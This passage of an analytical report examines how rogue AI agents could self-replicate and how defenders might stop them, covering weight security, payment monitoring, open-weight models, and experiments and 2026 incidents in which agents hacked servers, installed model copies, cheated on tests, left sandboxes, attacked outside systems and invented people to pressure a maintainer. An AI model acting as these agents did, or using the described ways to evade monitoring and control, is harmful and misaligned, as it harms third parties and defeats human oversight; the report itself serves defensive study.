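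The hackers prepared for months and have a state behind them, and Elliptic expects them to use established brokers and Chinese money-laundering networks. A new rogue agent would have none of these contacts, so it might make mistakes that experienced launderers avoid, which would help the defender.

### Starving or rationing

Even if payment monitoring misses some of an agent's money, it raises the income the agent needs to run each copy. If firms freeze a share q of that income, the agent needs to take in 1/(1 − q) dollars for every dollar of rent. At the Binance rate of 45%, a two-processor copy that rents for $3,946 a month requires a monthly income of about $7,200. If firms froze 99%, the copy would require almost $395,000 a month.

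An agent might conceivably manage that for one copy. For 100 copies it would need more than $39 million a month, which would be much harder to steal or earn without attracting attention. Very good monitoring could therefore keep the number of rented copies small even if it couldn't prevent the first one. (The sum assumes many small payments, so that the average means something. An agent with a single payment either gets it through or doesn't.)

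Payment firms may freeze almost none of the money that the agent earned. The FBI could publish the Binance thieves' addresses because it knew which coins they had taken. If an agent writes software for a client who pays in bitcoin, there is no theft to trace the coins from, and the client may not know that the freelancer has no operator. To block e, payment firms would have to find out who controls a wallet instead of where its money came from. The systems described above check who is in control only when a customer opens an account or an approved agent identifies itself.

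Targeting the provider's own finances may be more promising. A company that rents out processors has to pay for hardware, staff and electricity, and most of its suppliers want ordinary money. If it accepts bitcoin, it will usually have to sell the coins through an exchange or a broker. Exchanges and card companies could refuse to serve providers that don't check their customers. They wouldn't need to identify any rogue agents, and the refusal would cover earned money as well as stolen money. Providers would then have to check identities or find a broker that asks no questions, as the Binance hackers are expected to do. An agent can get round an identity check by paying someone to pass it.

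## What does securing model weights achieve when open models exist?

Weight security is meant to keep an agent from getting a model, while identity checks and payment monitoring are meant to keep it from getting a machine. On the reference tree, weight security counters leaf w1, stealing the weights of a closed model, which six of the 18 minimal attacks use. Preventing every such theft would still leave the other 12 open, because an agent can download an open-weight model (w2) or use a hosted model through someone else's account (w3).

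Perfect weight security has the same value as a perfect identity check by this count, which is based on every copy being equally dangerous. However, a copy of the best closed model could do things that a copy of an open one can't.

### How a company guards its weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights are the part of a model most worth guarding. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and needs little more than computers to run them. The weights are also easier to guard than the model's design, which many engineers have to know and could leak from memory. Most people and programs that use a model never need to read its weights, so the company can give them an interface that returns only the model's answers.

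On a laboratory's own tree, w1 would be an AND node, because a thief has to both read the weights and get them out of the building or network. Blocking either step prevents the theft. The ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cover both steps.

An employee needs a colleague's approval and a company-managed device to access the weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page can't copy, and the most powerful cloud logins expire every hour. The system also refuses sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own machine. Some data-centre processors also keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model is running, so that even the machine's administrator can't read them.

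To make it harder to get the weights out, the company stops its systems from saving them to outside storage and limits how fast data can leave. The speed limit works because the file is so big. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so the time a thief needs to send it is 8 trillion divided by the speed of the outgoing link in bits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
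|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The limit on outgoing data is low enough if the company would notice a theft before the transfer finishes. A company that needs three weeks to notice would have to keep the limit below 4.4 megabits per second, while one that notices within a day could allow about 90. The limit has to apply to all outgoing links combined, or a thief could use several at once. It should also be lower still to allow for compression, since halving the file size halves the transfer time.

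A low bandwidth limit restricts normal service less than it might seem to, because a language model's customers mostly receive text. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, though images and video need far more. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so the company must also control who can read the file.

### Which attackers this would stop

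RAND grades security from 1 to 5 by the attacker it should stop. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that RAND also estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each of 38 distinct attacks. Level 1 stops amateurs and level 3 stops criminal gangs or insiders, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for level 5, defines that level as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers.

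The speaker in the FAR.AI talk notes that companies don't publicly state their level on this scale. But Anthropic has published which attackers it plans for. Its "ASL-3" protections, in force since May 2025, should stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company recommends the industry aim for RAND's level 4.

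A state that stole the weights would become the model's new operator, so the theft alone wouldn't reach the root of the reference tree. But the theft would create a second place from which an agent could escape, probably with less outside scrutiny than the first.

These categories describe human attackers, and it isn't obvious where a rogue agent belongs. If it attacks from outside, the danger depends on its hacking skills. But a model that tries to copy out its own weights starts inside the company and may already have legitimate work there. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent that works on those systems would be in much the same position.

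Anthropic analyses this risk separately and relies partly on other AI models to watch its agents. In February, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by most employees' agents. It flagged about 10,000 a week, and after further automatic filtering a researcher read about 20 transcripts. The blog's account of the August report describes a case that the monitoring missed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started helpers with their permission checks switched off. Staff found out only because one helper deleted a large number of other jobs. Copying a file quietly would not have caused visible damage, although the limit on outgoing data might still have caught it.

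An agent can also act without permission while its weights stay where they are. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated one such case, in which agents that OpenAI was running joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

A single theft can have permanent effects. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. If somebody posts a stolen model online, every later agent can download it, so getting the weights no longer requires a theft (w1) and is as easy as w2.

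### How far behind are the open models?

RAND left open-weight models out of its report because guarding copies of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. Nobody can block w2 for models already released, since their developers can't withdraw them. Developers of closed models still have a lead over open ones.

Most estimates of that lead measure the time between the release of a leading open-weight model and the earlier release of the first closed model that performed as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects separate estimates for general ability and for hacking in *Open-weight models*. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are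 now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Test scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
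| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but results vary between tests. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, whereas CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a six-month-old closed model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be more accurate.

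All these estimates also compare open models with closed models that a company has announced or released, but a thief might take a newer model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal Anthropic model that the company has no plans to release.

Open models' lag behind closed ones now matters little for replication itself, because at least some open models can already replicate. The skill needed to set up a copy doesn't rise when the best closed models improve. GLM-5.2 completed every step in Anthropic's tests, and the agents that installed Qwen3.5-122B on other machines used a model weaker than the leading ones.

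But the best open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so going by memory alone, a copy would need three servers with eight H100 processors each. These would cost about $47,000 a month at the October price used above for smaller models. An agent with less money has to settle for a weaker model. On Mozilla's chart of a general ability index, the best open model that fits on one server scores 52.6 and the best that fits on a single processor scores 40, which are 10 and 23 points below the top. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the frontier within a year, so a cheap copy might trail the frontier by up to a year rather than a few months.

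Better weight security wouldn't necessarily preserve the lead either, because rivals can catch up without stealing any weights. They can learn the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these aren't stored in a single file and that someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a closed model's answers. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attempt if training on them improves the new model. It shortens and rewrites some of its newest model's visible reasoning to make the transcripts less useful, but says this defense is "not yet highly robust".

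### Copying an agent without its model

An agent that uses a hosted model (w3) has very little to copy. The forum post on personality self-replicators estimates that the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. These files hold the agent's instructions and character, and the rest of the program is free to download. Even with a long history of notes, the total would probably stay around a megabyte. A link limited to 1 megabit per second would take 93 days to transfer a one-terabyte model, but only 0.4 seconds to transfer 50 kilobytes.

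The new copy also needs a key to an account. A theft from METR in March 2026 shows how long a stolen key can stay useful.

METR (2026) reports that a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a login page. The AI-written app had a flaw that silently switched off the login, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got an agent there to reveal its key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. That would pay for about 7,000 of AISI's long hacking tests, at roughly $85 each for Claude Opus 4.6.

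METR gave several reasons for taking so long to notice. Its staff often run very large tests and were used to odd error messages, and not all of them could see on the usage dashboard when the key was hitting its limits. The developer had given METR free access, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can. A customer who pays for every request would probably have noticed sooner, though a copy that used only a few dollars a day might never stand out on a large company's bill.

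Once somebody notices, w3 is easier to stop than w1 or w2 because the model runs on the company's own computers. The company can close the account, and every copy that uses it stops working, wherever those copies are. If 100 copies on 100 hijacked machines share one key, cancelling the key stops them all at once, whereas somebody would have to find and clean all 100 machines if each copy had its own weights. The agent could give each copy its own key, but then it would have to steal or buy 100 keys.

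Closing an account can be quick. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. According to the security blog's account of the August report, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But by then the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. In both cases, detection took weeks, far longer than the response.

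To notice a rogue agent sooner, a company has to look at more than one request at a time, because a single request from the agent may look like any other. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, and has detected the theft of several customers' keys only by comparing many requests over time. Some customers currently pay for a service that keeps no data, and they lose that privacy under the change.

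Participants in the LessWrong discussion of personality self-replicators disagreed about how easy the agents would be to spot. One argued that a growing population would leave a large trail. Another replied that AI companies process tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, every day, and that a successful agent would try to blend in. A few careful copies could probably go unnoticed, but a population that doubles every week would be harder to hide, at least from a company that hosts most of it.

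An agent that loses its account can get another key or switch to an open-weight model (w2). A company can't prevent the switch, but switching still leaves the agent worse off, which the reference tree doesn't show.

### Splitting the root by capability

The main argument for securing model weights is that it limits how capable an escaped agent can be. An agent running on a weak open model instead of the best closed one would fail at more break-ins, earn less money and make more mistakes that give it away. A tree with a yes-or-no root doesn't show this benefit, because a copy still runs outside anyone's control in both cases.

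An analyst can include this by drawing separate trees for separate goals and keeping only the leaves that lead to each. If M stands for everything under MACHINES, the original root is (w1 OR w2 OR w3) AND M. If the goal is a copy as capable as the best closed models, open-weight models aren't good enough, so the formula becomes (w1 OR w3) AND M. If the copy must also keep running after the company closes its account, it needs its own weights, which leaves w1 AND M.

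| Goal | Minimal attacks | Cut on the model side |
|---|---|---|
| Any working copy | 18 | {w1, w2, w3} |
| A copy as capable as the best closed models | 12 | {w1, w3} |
| The same, with its own weights | 6 | {w1} |

For the original goal, the cut on the model side is useless in practice because nobody can block w2. If the goal is a copy as capable as the best closed models, the cut has only two leaves, and the companies that own those models can act on both by guarding the weights and closing accounts. If the goal is a capable copy that no company can switch off, securing the weights closes all of the attacks by itself, compared with a third of them for the original goal.

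Splitting the root also shows why hosted models deserve more attention than their six attacks suggest. An agent that runs its own model is limited by its machine. With a single data-centre processor, the best open model it can run scores 40 on Mozilla's chart. With a key to a leading hosted model, the same agent would have a score of about 63 or more, and so would a copy on a television box. Closing the account would take the agent with one processor back to 40 and leave the television box with hardly any model at all. (The index measures general ability, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how much harm a copy could do.)

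How long the benefit lasts depends on whether "as capable as the best closed models" is a fixed level or a moving one. If it means the level of the best closed model available on 3 December 2026, and the lag stays between 93 days and seven months, an open model will reach it between early March and early July 2027. Leaf w2 then returns to the tree, and securing weights no longer blocks the goal. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before everyone has something similar without the safeguards. If the level rises with the best closed models, w2 stays off the tree for as long as open models trail.

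A fixed level is the better choice when the victim isn't improving. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An agent doesn't need the newest model to attack people who are waiting for an update. A moving level makes more sense when defenders use the newest models themselves, as when a company searches its own network for intruders, because an agent that is five months behind stays at a disadvantage.

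The separate trees also don't show that an agent can reach one goal on the way to another. For example, a copy that runs an open-weight model can look for keys to a better hosted model or try to steal closed weights. Many weak copies might also do more harm than one strong copy, and a tree with a single copy at its root can't show this.

Defending one leaf well can also lead attackers to try another. According to the blog, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as companies check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, because a thief then has fewer other ways to use a model without its safeguards. A company that gets better at closing stolen accounts should therefore expect more attempts to steal its weights.

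## What stops an agent that hijacks machines instead of renting them?

Cloud providers and payment firms get no chance to refuse an agent that breaks into a server (h) or takes over household devices (d). Both machine-side cuts on the reference tree include these two leaves, so a defender who wants to deny an agent every machine has to stop hijacking as well as renting.

Hijacking takes two steps, which the reference tree combines into a single leaf. The agent has to both get into the machine and get a copy of itself running there, so a countermeasure that reliably blocked either step would stop the hijacking. On a server with the right processors, running a copy is fairly easy, but getting in depends on how well the owner guards it. Criminals have taken over millions of household devices with ordinary malware, but very few of those devices could run a capable model.

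### Copying onto servers

An early experiment tested only the second step. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a target machine and told them to replicate, without explaining how. The target was a separate software environment on the researchers' own server. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy ran independently of the original and answered messages.

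Each of 32 systems had ten tries at copying itself, and 11 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers also gave agents an unrelated task and let them come across signs that someone planned to shut them down. In some of these trials, the agent copied itself to another machine without being told to.

Air and colleagues added the break-in by prompting the agent to hack into a named server, extract its login details and install a working copy of a model and its agent program. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered a request.

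| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Runs in which it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 11 of 59 |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of runs. But refusals are weak protection, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

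Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out nine months apart, and nearly all the improvement between them, from 6% to 81%, was in the second step, installing a model on a machine the agent already controlled. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in all 37 that it didn't refuse. Opus 4 then usually failed to transfer the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the installed model to respond. The rise is little evidence of better hacking, because all three Claude models broke into the servers easily.

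Each server ran one web application with one simple, planted flaw. The server had no intrusion detection, no firewall for web traffic and no limit on repeated requests. The application also stored a login for the whole machine, which real applications rarely expose. The agent knew the server's address in advance, and the server had suitable processors and enough disk space. Air and colleagues didn't test whether the agent could find vulnerable servers with such processors, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

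They did test whether copies can make further copies. When they restarted the experiment from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At these rates, an agent with one try at each server would get through all three about once in a thousand attempts, though a real agent could usually try again.

A worm built by a group led from the University of Toronto shows how much retrying helps. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms such as WannaCry carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they exploit stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto worm, which uses an open-weight model to work out an attack for each machine it finds.

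The researchers released the agent 15 times, for seven days each, into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. On average, it gained administrator access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20. Its model was small enough to run on one data-centre processor and often wrote faulty attack code, so only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine worked. It still spread because its copies kept retrying machines that had resisted earlier attacks.

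The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It read the published security advisories and worked out attacks from them. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model can exploit only the flaws that were public when it was trained.

This experiment was also simplified. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and the researchers wrote a program around the model that supplied attack techniques, managed its connections and shared stolen passwords among the copies. In the main runs, the copies used models on a shared pool of processors and didn't have to install their own. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately on real processors, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

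Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a processor that could run the model. Copies on the other 28 were designed to send their questions to a model on a more powerful machine. An agent like this can spread through ordinary office computers as long as it controls a few servers that can run the model.

### Copying onto household devices

Anthropic's study of October 2026 tested parts of the process on cheap or simulated devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments:

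- **Setting up a model.** Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. These ranged from a hobbyist's circuit board to data-centre processors, so most were far more powerful than a television box.
- **Sharing a model.** Fifteen Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, together ran a model with 26 billion parameters, Gemma4-26B-A4B. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute.
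- **Spreading.** GLM-5.2 moved through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

In the spreading experiment, every device had a control port open to the network without a password, so the agent hardly had to break in. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because its weights take up more than a terabyte. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2, so the installed model probably could not have continued the spread by itself.

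Slow hardware is a further obstacle. Conventional malware can start running within seconds, but Anthropic estimated that at the speed of its television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would take 71 to 150 hours.

Even millions of hijacked devices would provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of such devices, had more than two million at its peak. Anthropic calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100 processors. At the October price of $2.74 an hour each, an agent could rent 40 H100s for about $2,600 a day.

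Hijacked televisions are therefore a poor substitute for rented servers if the agent runs its own model. They are much more useful to an agent that uses a hosted model (w3).

Anthropic forecast that models in the 30-billion-parameter class could complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026. It based this on past gains on a general index of AI ability and, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, stressed that the projection was rough. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expected small models that spread by copying their own weights to follow soon afterwards. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that he would have put the time to be "really worried" at around summer 2027.

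In early December 2026 the deadline was still a few weeks away, and the evidence was mixed. Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the right size, had passed a similar test on servers in May, breaking in and installing itself in a third of the runs it didn't refuse. But the small models that Anthropic tested on devices in October couldn't finish the sequence. The forecast also covers only the model's ability. A more capable model of the same size would still produce about 18 words a minute on fifteen television boxes, unless somebody also found a more efficient way to run it.

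### The critics and the researchers

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, objected that Air and colleagues tested their agents in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". He told The Guardian that the results might look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

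Air and colleagues largely agree about the servers. They list the missing defenses and say their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in. The results for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 fit this, since both models broke in whenever they tried but rarely produced a working copy. Even these servers were hard for some open-weight models, though. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control in only 36% of the runs it didn't refuse.

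O'Reilly's other objection is about size. He compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. An expert called Watkins makes a similar point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, and adds that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate this way.

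This is a good argument against an agent that copies the largest model, but it is weaker against one that installs a smaller model, as Opus 4.6 did, or connects to a hosted model. Air and colleagues also reply that companies working with AI move files of this size all the time.

Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor who disputed whether Anthropic's television boxes held real copies, also questions how much is new. Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers that he studied, already ran on many kinds of device in 2016, but its human authors had to adapt the malware to each kind. An AI agent could do that work, though Bailey told Engadget that Anthropic hadn't shown this convincingly, because the break-in was trivial. He expects AI to "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without producing new kinds of attack.

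Guan and colleagues call the threat fundamentally new, but their argument is also economic. Until now, an attacker could pay experts to tailor an attack to one valuable target, or send the same fixed attack to millions of machines. Their worm tailors its attack to every machine, and because it runs on stolen processors, each additional machine costs the attacker nothing. Bailey and the Toronto group disagree more about whether to call the threat new than about what defenders should expect.

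Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, made the strongest claim. He told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The longest chain in the experiments covered only three prepared servers, and nobody was trying to stop it. Anthropic's researchers were more cautious about their own results, writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

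### Break-ins at real companies

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders' systems. Nobody had planted flaws in these systems, so the incidents are better evidence about the first step of hijacking than any of the experiments.

| Who ran the agents | What the agents had to do | Internet access | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
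| OpenAI | Find a hidden answer by exploiting a piece of test software | Off, but the agents found a way out | 8 days after the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Take a hidden piece of information from a fictional target | On by mistake, though the prompt said there was none | About 7 months in the slowest case |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network | On deliberately | 3 days |

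All three had switched off or reduced the safeguards that public versions of the models have, to measure what the models could do. None of these tasks involved replication.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the first incident mainly to agents trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Stuck agents looked for the answers online, left each other messages on an internal server and began to divide the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that took part from separate sandboxes.

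On 10 July, one agent found and shared 14 Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally left public. The next day, the agents used these logins and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also took control of an application on another cloud platform, Modal, and used it as a base. Some agents noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but they carried on.

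Anthropic's models attacked outside systems in four incidents, one of them in January. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environments connected to the internet. The prompts described a fictional exercise but didn't specify which systems were off limits. One model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's.

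In the most serious case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an e-mail address to register, and a phone number to get the address. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to pay for a number. Unable to buy one, it found a free e-mail service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

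In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation after re-running parts of the Mythos 5 record with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

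AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in other runs too.

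These incidents answer part of O'Reilly's objection, because the agents that entered Hugging Face got past a real company's defenses. They don't show that the models want to replicate. Together, the incidents and the experiments cover both steps of leaf h, but with different models. Leading closed models running in large data centres carried out the most serious break-ins, whereas the models that installed their own weights were small open ones that attacked easy targets.

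That gap may not last. If open models trail closed ones in hacking by three to seven months, they could match the closed models of July 2026 between October 2026 and February 2027. It might take somewhat longer, because the usual estimates of the lag compare released models, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

### Closing the ways in

"Get into a server" is an OR node. The experiments and incidents show at least four routes below it, and each needs a different countermeasure.

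| Way in | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A known flaw that the owner hasn't patched | Toronto worm | Patching |
| A flaw that nobody has reported | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Finding it first; isolation to limit the damage |
| A stolen, default or missing password | Hugging Face logins; Anthropic's simulated devices | Secure defaults; cancelling exposed logins |
| Persuading a person or program to install the agent's code | Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Reviewing code; trying it in a sealed environment first |

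Patching fully closes only the first route, and an agent can quickly move to another. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team began investigating the internal server that the agents had been misusing. The team blocked a known way to gain higher privileges, removed exposed logins and rebuilt the server. By 8 July, the agents had found a new way to leave messages and reach the internet.

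An agent can also look for a different machine. Suppose each attempt on a randomly chosen server has a 1% chance of success. After 300 independent attempts, the agent has a 95% chance of having entered at least one. If better patching halves the chance per attempt to 0.5%, the agent needs about 600 attempts for the same result. The extra attempts take time and give owners more chances to notice, but the attack at this leaf remains possible.

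The order in which a defender secures machines therefore matters. An agent with its own model needs a server with suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have them. Securing those would do more to stop such an agent than securing the same number of ordinary servers. In a network like the Toronto one, an agent shut out of the five powerful machines could still take over the other 28, but all its copies would depend on a model running elsewhere and would stop working if they were cut off from it.

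Secure defaults are the easiest way to protect household devices, because a manufacturer can apply them to every unit it sells without relying on the owners. If a device ships with its control port off, the attack in Anthropic's experiment fails. The UK has banned easily guessable default passwords on such devices. However, a rule for new devices doesn't protect old ones, and an agent can use an old television box for as long as it stays plugged in.

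Carefully chosen passwords can still leak, as the 14 Hugging Face logins did. Owners can limit the damage by searching for exposed logins and making logins expire quickly. This is urgent once an agent is inside a network, because its copies can share the passwords they find, as each copy of the Toronto worm did with all the others.

Isolation limits how far an agent can get after any of the four kinds of break-in. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of "zero trust", which means that a machine requires proof of permission even for requests from inside its own network. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from one part of the system to several groups of machines in about a day, and stricter separation might have confined them to the first part. A household can similarly put its television box on a separate network from its computers, though this protects the computers more than the box.

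Whether the fourth route works depends on people. A careful maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case, but fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's package. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance, and no technical barrier, prevented a worse result. An agent that can write to thousands of maintainers can succeed even if only one of them is careless.

### Noticing the copy

A defender who can't close every way into a machine can try to block the second step, running a copy of the agent on it. The agent must complete this step whichever of the four routes it used to get in, so a countermeasure at this point covers all four.

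The most obvious sign of a hijacking is the arrival of the model's weights. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and each replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes. The agent can make the transfer less conspicuous by sending the file more slowly.

| Time for the transfer | Average speed needed for 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 529 megabits per second |
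| 1 day | 11 megabits per second |
| 10 days | 1.1 megabits per second |

A company might easily overlook a steady flow of 1.1 megabits per second, but at that rate each transfer takes ten days. Monitoring for large transfers therefore forces an agent to send data slowly or risk being caught, provided that somebody acts on the alert.

The weights also don't have to come from the attacking machine. Some of Air and colleagues' agents downloaded them from Hugging Face, which looks like ordinary work at an AI company. The same download would stand out on an accountant's server, but that server probably couldn't run the model. The machines most useful to the agent are often the ones where a large download is least suspicious. Their owners could keep a list of approved models and block or investigate downloads of any others.

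An agent can avoid the transfer by using a model that runs elsewhere. Its program may then take up only 50 kilobytes, too little to trigger any alarm based on size. If a company hosts the model, it can block harmful requests and close the account. Anthropic found that the filters it uses on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have stopped its three main incidents. If the agent instead runs its own model on another hijacked server, the owners of the smaller machines would have to notice the connection to that server.

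A copy with its own weights can also be detected after the transfer, because it uses the processor whenever it runs. Air and colleagues list unusual processor activity, new model-serving programs and network scanning as other possible signs. An owner who knows which jobs each processor should be running can check for extra ones, even months after the weights arrived. This is easier in a company with ten servers than in a research laboratory where hundreds of people start new jobs every day.

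AISI's case shows that unusual traffic can reveal an agent even when nobody is looking for it. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the misbehaviour had started three days earlier, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert.

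### Repairing faster with AI

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before an agent exploits them. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm so that it patches the weaknesses it finds. Owners have some advantages over intruders in this search, such as access to the source code and permission to test every machine openly. The search is also one of the few ways to deal with unreported flaws, which ordinary patching can't fix.

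After someone finds a flaw and writes a fix, someone still has to install the fix on every machine. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn a Firefox fix into a working attack before users received the update.

Suppose a fix comes out on Monday, an agent has a working attack by Wednesday, and the average machine gets the fix 30 days after its release. The average machine is then exposed for 28 days. If AI lets the developer write the fix in an hour instead of a week, the fix comes out sooner, but the machine is still exposed for 28 days. Installing the fix within a day of its release would remove the exposure. If AI helps developers publish many more fixes and owners install them no faster, agents could have more usable attacks at any given time.

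Faster repair will therefore help most where updates install themselves, as they do in many browsers and phones. To benefit, a company that tests every update for weeks would have to shorten those tests, perhaps with AI's help, and accept that an update will occasionally break something. Faster repair won't help a television box whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, and the owner can only isolate the box or throw it away.

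## When does takedown outpace copying?

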